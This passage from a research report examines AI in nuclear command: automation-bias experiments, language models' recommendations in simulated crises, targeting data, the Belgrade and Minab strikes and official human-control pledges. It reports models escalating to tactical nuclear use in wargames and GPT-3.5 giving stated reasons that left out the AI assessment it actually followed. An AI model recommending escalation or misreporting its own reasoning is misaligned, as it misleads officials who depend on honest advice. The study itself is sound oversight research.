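The aid still raised the overall score, from about 84 correct responses out of 100 to 89. A tester who looked only at that score would have approved the aid. In missile warning, a few more correct responses to routine events would not make up for one false attack report that officers believed.

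Skitka also investigated why people make commission errors. In a written scenario, 70 students had to shut down one of two aircraft engines. A computer and the gauges indicated faults in different engines, and the researchers told the students how reliable each source was. The students generally chose the more reliable source and showed no overall preference for the computer. This suggests that people in the simulator followed false instructions mainly because they did not look at the gauges, rather than because they looked and trusted the computer more.

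### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

Professional experience offers some protection, but the amount varies between studies. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes a 2023 experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues tested 27 radiologists. Each rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

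| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The gap somewhat overstates the harm from wrong advice, because it is measured against correct advice, which may have raised the scores in the middle column, rather than against no advice. Even so, very experienced radiologists got more than half of the cases wrong when the suggestion was wrong.

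Expertise appeared to offer more protection in a smaller follow-up, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 23 per cent of readings, down from 63 per cent without AI. Very experienced readers did so in 63 per cent of readings both with and without AI. Each figure rests on only 30 readings, so a modest effect on experts remains possible.

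Radiologists gain expertise by reading thousands of real cases and learning the outcomes of many of them. Warning officers have no real attacks to learn from, so even after 20 years of service they may be expert only in false alarms.

### Friend or enemy aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave a military task to 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the recommendation was correct.

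Participants changed their answer 23 per cent of the time. Among those given AI advice, the predicted rate was 20 per cent for people who knew least about AI, 25 per cent for people with some knowledge and 16 per cent for those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret the peak as overconfidence that comes with a little knowledge. Some participants switched from a wrong answer to a right one, however, so switching was not always an error.

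Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the original sample. In the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 per cent of trials, against 9.0 per cent for the civilians. These are percentages of all trials, including those in which the advice was right. A statistical model that adjusted for skill and background predicted that, when the advice was wrong, 8 per cent of cadets and 18 per cent of civilians would follow it.

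The adjustment matters because the cadets were much better at the task. They got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, while the civilians got 52 per cent, close to what guessing would achieve. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The cadets also took the test in 2025, three years after the civilians, so West Point's training is only one possible explanation for the difference.

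### Rejecting good advice

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, far more often than they accepted wrong advice. This figure is probably too high. The cadets' results cover 516 trials, about as many as the easier rounds in which they would have received any AI advice (236 cadets, five rounds each, with AI advice in 44 per cent of them). The total therefore seems to include trials where the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer, so a cadet who was already right and didn't switch would count as having rejected good advice.

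Better evidence of aversion comes from two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel were tested with a replica of an AI system used in military targeting. Participants showed strong algorithm aversion instead of automation bias, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage, according to an abstract quoted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). If the same caution applied to nuclear weapons, officers would be less likely to act on a false alarm but more likely to dismiss a true one. However, a soldier who declines a recommended strike may believe the machine's assessment and still think the strike is wrong.

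Both kinds of mistake reduce how well people and machines perform together. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, teams of humans and AI did better than humans alone, but worse than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since repeated their analysis for generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, they used AI agents to collect 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. Teams of humans and AI scored 0.53 standard deviations (the usual measure of how widely scores are spread) above humans alone. If scores follow a bell curve, the average team beat about 70 per cent of people working alone. In the 171 results that included a score for the AI alone, teams scored 0.35 standard deviations below the better of the human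 alone and the AI alone, a larger shortfall than the 0.23 in the 2024 review.

The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, and results varied widely between experiments. Still, both reviews found that when a machine outperforms a person, the two together are usually less accurate than the machine alone. Officials therefore cannot assume that a human reviewer will keep the machine's correct answers and remove its errors. This is not a reason to remove people from nuclear decisions, because accuracy on a test does not measure authority or political judgement.

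### A simulated nuclear crisis

Tao's *AI-nuclear integration* describes an undergraduate thesis closer to the nuclear case. In its experiment, 113 participants worked through five imagined crises between the United States and North Korea. In each, they had 105 seconds to read 25 warning indicators, estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to strike first. After each of the first four, they learned whether North Korea had launched.

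Some participants also saw a risk assessment that they believed came from a military language model, although Tao controlled its contents. In the fifth crisis, the indicators did not look alarming, but the assessment gave a 67 per cent chance of a launch and recommended a pre-emptive strike. Among participants whose AI had seemed reliable until then, 31.4 per cent launched, compared with 8.8 per cent of those without an AI and 9.1 per cent of those whose AI had earlier made an obvious mistake.

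The percentages correspond to 11 of 35 people, 3 of 34 and 4 of 44, so the main result depends on about eight extra launches. Most participants had no relevant expertise. None received the same assessment from a human adviser, so the experiment cannot separate trust in machines from trust in advice generally. It does show that a recommendation can lead some people to launch even when they can read the contrary evidence.

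### What language models recommend

What advice people would get from a machine is a separate question from how they respond to it. Researchers study the advice itself by having language models play through simulated nuclear crises or answer questions about them, usually with no human participants.

In an early experiment, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), language models ran eight invented countries through a 14-day crisis, choosing from 27 actions. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that every model in that experiment was prone to sudden escalation, with no predictable pattern. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, but the experts did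 not receive the models' advice.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models play rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Claude Sonnet 4 used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini 3 Flash in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. Full strategic nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when a simulated accident escalated its chosen action. None of the models made a concession, even when losing.

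GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed to the difference. The finding is still worrying for missile warning, where there is always a deadline.

Models look much more restrained when asked for a single recommendation. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 76 escalation scenarios, varying the wording and the country each model advised. The models recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of their answers, and either threatening or using them in 8 to 23 per cent, depending on the model.

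The length of Payne's games explains part of the contrast with his results. If turns were independent, a player with a 2 per cent chance of using a nuclear weapon on each turn would use one in about 28 per cent of 16-turn games. That is still far below the rates Payne found. The models in his games were also trying to beat an opponent, which is a different task from advising a government.

The advice was also inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. For 24 per cent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. An official who asked only once would not see this variation. Models also chose a nuclear option more often when advising North Korea (31 per cent of answers) than when advising the United States (10 per cent), though some of this gap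 may reflect real differences in doctrine.

Multiplying these rates by the launch rates in Tao's experiment would not give a valid estimate of the risk of war, because the scenarios differ and Jensen and colleagues have no human answers for comparison. The risk also depends on whether officials follow the advice. A model that recommends a nuclear threat in 20 per cent of cases could be less dangerous than one that almost never does, if officials ignore the first and always follow the second.

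Tao also tested how models respond to advice. Without an AI assessment, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 never launched in the fifth crisis. When given one from an apparently reliable AI, GPT-3.5 launched in nine of ten runs and GPT-4 in four. Both models are old, but the result is a reason not to treat a second model as an independent check if it reads the first one's output.

### Testing the remedies

Training is the remedy with the best experimental support, although its effect depends on what people learn. In another of Skitka's simulator experiments, some students learned about omission and commission errors beforehand. They followed an average of 2.59 of six false instructions, compared with 3.84 for students with ordinary training, but missed as many events as those students when the aid was silent. Telling students that they must verify every instruction did not significantly help, and neither did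 displaying the word "Verify" on the screen.

Skitka also found no significant difference in either kind of error between 48 students working alone and 48 pairs who shared responsibility for monitoring. The second student in each pair also had arithmetic to do, as a real co-pilot has other duties. This result gives little support to the idea that having two people on a team is enough to catch a machine's mistakes.

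Letting people see a machine fail may reduce automation bias more than warning them that it can. In Tao's experiment, one earlier failure removed almost all of the AI's effect on launches. But the assessment in the test crisis was always false, so Tao did not test whether the same people would have dismissed a correct one. Training that taught officers to ignore every alarm would only replace automation bias with aversion.

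A sense of responsibility could also make people check more. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had airline pilots fly simulated flights with automation failures. Pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. Telling pilots that they would be accountable did not significantly change their performance, so it may be that careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable.

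The evidence on explanations is mixed. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people gained more from AI that gave explanations, but the experiments with explanations may have differed in other ways. In the Israeli experiments, explanations reduced aversion and made evaluation more thoughtful. Reducing aversion helps when the advice is right but could do harm when it is wrong. An explanation may also be false. In five of GPT-3.5's nine launches, its stated reasons left out the AI assessment and described the warning indicators as high-risk.

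Displaying uncertainty helps if people use it. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when Kahn and colleagues described the adviser as extensively tested as when they described it as still in testing. Skitka's engine scenario also suggests that people can weigh stated reliabilities sensibly. But *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes clinicians who followed wrong AI advice on chest X-rays even after learning that the system was unreliable. Tao's participants saw a figure of 67 per cent, implying a one-in-three chance that no attack was coming, yet nearly a third of those who trusted the AI launched. An accurate percentage would also be hard to calculate without data on real attacks.

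Requiring people to make a judgement before they see the advice is a plausible safeguard, but it is less well tested. Everyone in the aircraft experiments answered before seeing the advice, so those experiments cannot show what difference this made. Cadets and civilians followed wrong advice much less often than Skitka's students did, but the tasks were too different for a fair comparison. Committing to an answer could also make people defend it against good advice. A proper test would randomly vary whether people saw the advice before or after judging, and would include both true and false alarms.

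### From the laboratory to a real warning

Laboratory aids fail often because researchers need errors to study. Skitka's aid missed 6 per cent of events, and 30 per cent of the later suggestions to Dratsch's radiologists were wrong. A warning aid in service might go for years without a serious error. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people make more automation-bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Tao's participants had only four crises in which to learn to trust the AI, but officers could have years.

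Warning officers have one advantage over these participants, because they have seen thousands of sensor alerts turn out to be harmless and so have a reason to doubt the next one. An AI that filtered out the familiar false alarms would gradually deprive officers of that experience. The few alerts that remained would seem more credible, including any the model had wrongly let through.

The effect of high stakes is uncertain. In Skitka's engine scenario, the distance to the nearest airport made no difference, but nobody's life was actually at risk. The Israeli results suggest that people are more cautious when more lives could be lost. Tao notes that leaders in a real crisis might think harder and be more reluctant than the public to use nuclear weapons, but that stress and time pressure could make them worse at checking the machine's advice.

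The participants also differ from the people who would make the decision. The West Point cadets were about 22 years old. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, who are much closer to senior command, but it examined what shaped their trust in AI and did not test how they used its advice. Most participants decided alone, whereas a President would hear from several advisers in a conference.

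These experiments give good reason to expect a warning aid would change some decisions, but none provides a usable estimate of how often a President would follow a false alarm. Rautenbach (2025), in *Play to prevent*, proposes filling this gap with experimental wargames, in which researchers run a simplified crisis many times and vary one feature, such as whether players have AI advice. Governments could run such games with serving officers and their own software, but they would probably classify the results, so outside researchers might never see them.

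## War planning and targeting data as a route into weapon functions

Most experiments on machine advice tested people who had seconds or minutes to respond, whereas nuclear planners work months or years before a crisis. Some of what planners produce goes into the weapons as targeting data. A machine-learning model that helps them choose targets could therefore affect what a weapon does without sending it a signal, because authorised people would enter the model's output into the weapon.

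### How a plan becomes data

The United States drew up its first unified nuclear war plan in 1960. Until then the Air Force, the Navy and the regional commands had planned separately and often aimed at the same places. A joint staff in Omaha, Nebraska, combined their work into one target list and plan, the Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP). According to declassified histories, the first version, SIOP-62, would have used more than 3,000 weapons against roughly 1,000 aimpoints in the Soviet Union, China and their allies if all US forces had had time to prepare.

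Much of that number came from rules that officials set before anyone assigned a weapon. George Kistiakowsky, President Eisenhower's science adviser, reported after a visit to Omaha that the required levels of damage led to overkill. For example, if one weapon has an 80 per cent chance of destroying a target and the rule requires 95 per cent, planners must assign two weapons, which together have a 96 per cent chance (1 − 0.2²). If the rule requires 99 per cent, they must assign three, without anyone separately deciding that the target deserves a third weapon.

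The SIOP lost its name in 2003 and the US arsenal is much smaller now, but public accounts of nuclear planning still describe roughly the same steps:

1. **Guidance.** The President sets the aims, and the Pentagon turns them into instructions about which kinds of target to threaten.
2. **Intelligence.** Analysts find sites and record what each one is, such as a command post or a missile base.
3. **Target list.** Planners select the sites that fit the guidance.
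4. **Aimpoints.** They convert the targets into coordinates. One aimpoint may cover several neighbouring sites.
5. **Assignment and timing.** They match aimpoints with weapons that can reach them, and schedule the arrivals so that one explosion does not disable the next weapon.
6. **Options.** They group the strikes into attacks that the President can order.
7. **Loading.** Each missile or aircraft receives the data for its own part of the plan.

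Strategic Command does much of this work on the Integrated Strategic Planning and Analysis Network (ISPAN), which public acquisition reports describe as a group of linked systems at several levels of classification. One part lets staff at different headquarters work on a plan together. Another, the Mission Planning and Analysis System, supports detailed nuclear and conventional plans. Computers have helped match weapons with targets since the first SIOP. The public documents deal mainly with cost, schedule and broad purpose, and do not show whether any learned component selects or ranks nuclear targets.

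Planners finish most of the planning and targeting work in advance, so a launch order can be short. It identifies an option, and the weapon systems already hold the data that define that option. Missile crews have generally not known what their missiles are aimed at, so they cannot notice a wrong target.

### The mission-planning exemption

The Air Force's rules on targeting data seem to conflict. Its software manual covers programs that handle this data (paragraph 2.2.1) and protects the data as a critical signal. But a note exempts aircraft mission planning software because the operator shows human intent by entering the data.

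The rules are consistent if the critical signal begins when the operator enters the coordinates. The Department of the Air Force requires programme offices to trace every critical signal from human intent to the activation of the critical function, and to list all the components in between. On this reading, a fault that changes one digit after entry is a nuclear safety problem, but a target that was already wrong when the operator entered it is not, because the analysis doesn't cover what happened to the coordinates before entry.

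There are good arguments for exempting planning software from certification. The software cannot prearm or release a bomb, so an error in it cannot cause an unauthorised detonation. It also depends on maps, imagery and intelligence databases that change constantly. If the Air Force certified the software, it would be hard to justify not certifying the databases too, and the work would soon become unmanageable. Having a person enter the data also separates the planning computer from the weapon, which makes it harder for an intruder in one to reach the other.

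Certification might not help much anyway, because reviewers would check whether the planning software transfers coordinates accurately, not whether the building at those coordinates is a missile base.

One argument against the exemption is that entering data shows only that the operator intended the weapon system to receive it. An operator who types a latitude may not know what is there, and someone else usually chose the location. The manual also does not specify whether "entering" includes loading a prepared file. It is hard to argue that a crew loading a file of 5,000 values in one action has affirmed each one. However, such a direct transfer might bring the planning software partly back under the manual, which also covers programs that interface with nuclear weapon system software.

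The exemption also does not distinguish between kinds of planning software. The note would exempt a conventional program that calculates a route to a target a person has chosen and, for the same reason, a learned program that proposes the target.

The note applies only to aircraft, and the manual has no matching exemption for missiles, whose crews do not normally choose or enter targets. Software that prepares missile targeting data could therefore fall under paragraph 2.2.1 if it counts as "nuclear weapon system software". The manual does not mention ISPAN, so ISPAN's status under it is unclear.

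The exemption seems reasonable, but the reason given for it is weak. A stronger reason would be that other officials verify each target before the planning software receives it. The exemption would then be only as sound as that verification, which the manual does not regulate.

### A wrong site with correct coordinates

Suppose an intelligence agency uses a model to classify satellite images of military sites. One image shows a double fence, a railway siding and several earth-covered bunkers. In the training examples, these features nearly always meant missile storage, so the model labels the site "missile storage" with 97 per cent confidence. But the army left years ago, and a company now stores grain in the bunkers.

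An analyst with 300 images to review accepts the label. Planners add the site to the target list, measure its position to five decimal places of a degree, or about one metre, and assign it to a bomber. Later, during a war, the President orders an option that includes the site. The data then go through the following checks:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Every bit pattern is a permitted latitude or longitude | Pass |
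| The message has a valid authentication tag | Pass |
| The coordinates that the crew entered match the plan | Pass |
| The operator is authorised and makes both required affirmations | Pass |
| The weapon's navigation agrees with the stored target location | Pass |

The bomber releases the weapon, which destroys the grain store exactly as planned.

If a fault during transmission to the weapon had changed the third decimal place of the latitude by one, the aimpoint would have moved about 110 metres and the authentication check would have failed, triggering an alarm. The system has no check for the much larger error of misidentifying the site.

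One of the manual's rules nearly covers the case. The weapon system should send a safing command if its status changes so that a detonation "would violate human intent". The planners intended to destroy missiles, so destroying grain arguably violates their intent. But the weapon system's status has not changed, and the system has no information about the bunkers' contents.

The separation proposal would not prevent this strike either, because the model's only output could be a label that an analyst reads.

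### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade

An error of this kind has happened in a conventional war, without any machine learning. On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American B-2 bomber dropped five satellite-guided bombs on the coordinates its crew had received, which were those of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The bombs killed three Chinese journalists and injured about 20 other people.

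George Tenet, the director of the CIA, explained the error to a committee of the House of Representatives that July. The intended target was the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms procurement agency a few hundred metres away. CIA officers had its street address but not its exact position, so they estimated it from the numbering of buildings on parallel streets. Soldiers use a similar technique to find their own location in the field, but it is a poor way to locate a bombing target because numbers on neighbouring streets may not line up.

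Reviewers then checked the location against databases of places that aircraft must not strike. The embassy had moved in 1996, but all the databases still listed its old address across the river, so checking more than one could not reveal the mistake. Some American officials knew where the embassy was, but nobody had asked them because nobody was looking for an embassy. One intelligence officer suspected that the target was in the wrong place and contacted colleagues about it, but the strike went ahead.

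The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others. China did not accept the American explanation, and some press reports have suggested that the attack was deliberate. If Tenet's account is right, the result would have been the same even with a perfect aircraft, a perfect bomb and certified planning software. To catch the error, someone needed to check the target against a source that did not depend on the same old records.

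With a nuclear weapon, confusing two buildings a few hundred metres apart would make little difference to the destruction. Wrongly putting a site on the target list would be more serious, especially if the site is near a city that planners would otherwise have avoided.

### The school in Minab

A more recent case involving that kind of error occurred on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, when an American missile hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. The strike killed 156 civilians, including 120 children, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults. As of late November, the Pentagon had not published its inquiry, so what is known comes mostly from officials who spoke to journalists.

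The school building was once part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guards naval base. Just Security describes how it was fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016 and became a school with bright paint and playgrounds. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies intelligence to the US military, still labeled the building a military target. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that officers at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, had used the DIA's outdated data to create the target coordinates.

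凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American reporting, reports that at least one analyst had noticed the change and recorded it in 2019, in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. Senator Tim Kaine (2026) wrote to the Secretary of Defense that the school nevertheless "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target".

Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that senior commanders bypassed more general database alerts, which warned that intelligence on possible targets was badly out of date. Two of his sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. This is compatible with the account of the missing note, because commanders could have known that many records were old without knowing that an analyst had already found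 a school at one of the recorded sites.

People disagree about how far AI was to blame. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* takes its title from its sources' view, and says that reviewers with old information had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared new satellite images with earlier ones. Later reports list over-reliance on AI among the causes. According to 凤凰网, some Central Command staff had expected Palantir's targeting software, the Maven Smart System, to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir responded that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it.

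Both views could be right. No published account suggests that software created the false label, which was years old. But if staff took the lack of an alert to mean that the record was current, they made the same kind of omission error as the students in Skitka's study did when their automated aid gave no alert.

Target records can become outdated quickly. Suppose that 2 per cent of listed sites change their use each year. After seven years, about 87 per cent (0.98⁷) would still match their descriptions. In a list of 1,000 sites, about 130 entries would be wrong, even if all were correct at the start. An annual review would catch these changes only if reviewers looked at new evidence, rather than just confirming that the target file agreed with the intelligence database.

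Nuclear planners usually have more time than officers choosing targets in the first days of an air war, and they may well check each site more carefully, though their process is too secret for outsiders to know. But haste explains only part of what happened at Minab, because the Pentagon had about seven years to act on the analyst's note.

### Adaptive targeting

Adaptive targeting means updating targets and their priority as new intelligence arrives or conditions change. Saltini and colleagues contrast this with older planning, which relied on fixed flight profiles and strike options prepared in advance. They describe an approach in which AI tools continuously generate, evaluate and re-rank strike options. They expect targeting to be a secondary use of AI in nuclear command, after warning and decision support.

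The main attraction of machine learning here is that it could keep records current. A model could compare each new satellite image with the site's existing label and flag mismatches for an analyst to review, without needing authority to change the target list. This check was missing in Minab, where it might have detected a football pitch inside what the DIA still listed as a naval base.

The danger is greater when a model adds targets or moves them up the list. Saltini and colleagues give a simplified example in which a warning system detects a launch, decision-support software analyses the threat, and targeting functions re-prioritise targets. If the launch is a false alarm, the same error gives leaders a reason to strike and moves the supposed launch site up the list. An officer who saw the warning display and the target list agree might mistake this for confirmation.

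Faster planning also makes the mission-planning exemption harder to justify. A crew has some reason to trust a target it enters from a plan that staff spent months reviewing. If software revises the target list every few minutes, the crew still satisfies the rule by entering the latest version, but fewer people will have reviewed it.

US officials say they want AI to help with planning but not to make the decision. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, said in November 2024 that if the President asked him for a plan, he would rather return with options in "a couple of minutes" than in a couple of hours, according to TWZ. He said the command had no equivalent of the war-planning computer in the film *WarGames* and would never have one. In his written statement to Congress in March 2025, he called AI "central" to modernising nuclear command, Saltini and colleagues report.

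In March 2025, Major General Ty Neuman, a planner at the Air Force command responsible for bombers and land-based missiles, gave a more specific reason for human involvement. He said that AI is only as good as its data, and that if the data are corrupt, there is no way of knowing whether the output is sound. He concluded that a human must be in the loop. His conclusion follows only if that person can see more than the output, since otherwise they cannot detect corrupt data either.

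None of these statements is an admission that a model already picks nuclear targets. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, published in June 2026, argues that the kind of AI used in the Iran strikes is now coming to the nuclear arsenal. Its main concern is "left of launch" operations, which aim to stop an enemy's missiles before they take off, by cyberattack, sabotage or a pre-emptive strike. The article relies on government documents, contracting records and commanders' statements, which are better evidence of intentions than of what is in service. But the concern is serious, because a model's estimates of where mobile missiles are could make a first strike look feasible, and a leader might act on those estimates before any warning system had detected anything.

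### Choosing from a menu

Planning also limits what a President can order in practice. The several options in SIOP-62 differed mainly in how many forces had time to get ready, and much less in whom the United States would attack. General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, briefed President Kennedy on the plan in September 1961 and warned him that carrying out only part of it would involve grave risks. Kennedy had the legal authority to order a smaller attack, but his planners had not prepared for one. In 1974 President Nixon formally ordered planners to develop more limited options.

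If planners sort their targets into ten groups and the President can include or leave out each group, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible combinations. No President could compare them all in a few minutes, so somebody has to discard nearly all of them beforehand. A briefing book with five combinations contains less than half a per cent of the total.

If a learned planning tool discards some of the options, its errors may be harder to find than an error in a warning. Suppose the tool's data on enemy air defences are out of date, so it wrongly predicts that an attack limited to two remote military bases would fail. It gives the attack a low score, and staff leave that option out of the book. Years later, a President who wants the smallest possible response chooses the smallest one listed, which includes six bases and a port. The President acts freely and every official follows procedure, but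 nobody in the room knows that a smaller attack would have worked.

Human planners leave out good options too, as Kennedy discovered. A model could help by generating unusual combinations a staff would not have considered. If it could produce options within minutes, as Cotton hoped, a President who disliked all the prepared options could ask for another. In the late Cold War, a full revision of the SIOP took well over a year.

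But a plan made two minutes ago has not had the legal review and senior approval that standing plans receive, and its target data may be just as new. Officials could instead review a large set of machine-generated options in peacetime. They would have more time to find mistakes such as the grain store, but the President would again be choosing from options that other people had fixed before the crisis.

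## Advisory-only rules and how advice comes to decide

Officials usually answer worries about machine-made warnings, target lists and options by saying that the machine will only advise. Under an advisory-only rule, a component may inform or recommend, but only people may make the decision and carry it out. Higgins (2025) states this principle in the title of *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions*, but adds that human control of the final decision may not prevent a disaster if people stop checking the machine's output.

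Engineers can check whether a component is connected to a launch system more easily than they can check whether the person it advises is free to reject its advice. That freedom can shrink even if no one changes the rule or the software.

### What the official pledges rule out

In the best-known pledge, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). National security adviser Jake Sullivan told reporters that it was the first time the two countries had made this statement, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024). The one-sentence pledge does not cover whatever informs the decision, and it does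 not define "human control". In 2026, the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* still found it unclear whether either country had taken any steps in line with the pledge.

The US Congress wrote its own version into section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025. The section, *Sense of Congress with respect to use of artificial intelligence*, endorses AI as a way to strengthen early-warning networks and make planning more efficient. It also protects "the principle of requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". Read literally, this principle applies only after the President has decided. It would count against a system that sent out a launch order by itself, but it does not address how the President reached the decision. The section uses the words "should not" and contains no penalty, spending ban or reporting duty. A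 stricter bill, the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023, would have barred federal spending on systems that launch nuclear weapons without meaningful human control, but Congress did not pass it.

US Strategic Command has stated its position mostly in speeches and testimony. General Anthony Cotton, then its head, said in October 2024 that AI would inform leaders faster but "we must never allow artificial intelligence to make those decisions for us", TWZ reports. In March 2026 his successor, Richard Correll, told Congress that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission, according to the Arms Control Association. The two statements are compatible, but Correll describes a dependence on AI that Cotton's statement does not limit.

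In its 2026 report to a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, quoted by the Arms Control Association, the US government promises to keep a person in the loop in every case, both to inform the President's decisions to start or end nuclear use and to carry them out. Its 2022 promise covered "all actions critical to" informing and executing such decisions. The latest wording drops "critical", so officials can no longer exempt a step by calling it minor. But it also drops "all actions", so one officer somewhere in the chain might be enough to satisfy it.

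The Arms Control Association has collected statements from other governments, which use different words. Britain promised in 2022 to maintain "human political control" of its weapons regardless of any AI in its strategic systems, which suggests control by political leaders and not just any authorised person. A Chinese white paper of November 2025 calls for people to take "ultimate responsibility", which a government could assign after the event. Russia's 2026 report gives human judgement a "decisive role". India said in February 2026 that nuclear decisions would remain under human control, and Pakistan supports the principle and urges every nuclear-armed state to endorse it. The association lists no pledge from Israel or North Korea.

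The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), resolution 80/23, is the broadest text. It demands human control and oversight of nuclear command systems as a whole, including those that use AI. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies under which these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". Its preamble mentions the main dangers of advice, distorted decision-making and shortened response times.

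The resolution is not binding, and no nuclear-armed state voted for it. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations record lists France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, Britain and the United States among the nine. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, from the Singapore research school RSIS, explains the objections. France, Britain and the United States objected that the text left out AI's potential benefits for nuclear command, and China, which abstained, reasoned similarly. Russia thought the nuclear-armed states should discuss the matter among themselves first. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that a broader resolution on military AI drew only five abstentions in committee that November, compared with 44 for the nuclear one. Much of the hesitation was therefore specific to nuclear command.

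Little had changed by December 2026. The 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called that month for human control of all such weapons, but all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, according to the Daily Sitka Sentinel's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026). Separate talks on autonomous weapons had ended in November with a commitment, weakened by Russian opposition, to develop regulations by 2028, according to Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

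The differences in wording matter most in borderline cases. The table gives a plain reading of five texts, and none of the governments has confirmed these readings.

| Text | A machine launches on its own | A machine launches under conditions a leader set in advance | A leader approves a machine's recommendation without examining it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | Ruled out | Unclear | Allowed |
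| Section 1638 | Against US policy | Against US policy | Allowed |
| US report, 2026 | Ruled out | Probably ruled out | Allowed |
| British strategy, 2022 | Ruled out | Unclear | Allowed |
| Resolution 80/23 | Ruled out | Probably ruled out | Unclear |

The middle case is uncertain because a leader who set the conditions could claim to have made the decision already. The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, described in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), is close to this case. It would automatically pass launch authority to a lower-level officer if it could not reach the leadership during a nuclear attack. The Biden–Xi sentence would permit this because a person still decides, but a promise of political control probably would not.

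None of the texts sets a minimum time for review or requires evidence that does not come from the machine. In a July 2026 speech for the Arms Control Association, Kimball proposed a rule limiting the advice itself by keeping AI-assisted software out of the selection of nuclear targets, both in war plans and during a conflict.

### Collision avoidance

Airliners carry a device called TCAS, which tracks nearby aircraft through their transponders. It follows written rules and uses no machine learning. It first gives a "traffic advisory", which alerts the crew to another aircraft. If the two aircraft keep converging, it gives a "resolution advisory", such as "climb", about 15 to 35 seconds before their closest approach. The devices on the two aircraft coordinate, so one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend".

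On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo aircraft were converging at the same height near Überlingen, in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich, working alone, noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seconds later, the Tupolev's automatic collision-avoidance system (TCAS) announced "climb" and the Boeing's announced "descend". The Tupolev crew followed the controller and the Boeing crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended until they collided. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

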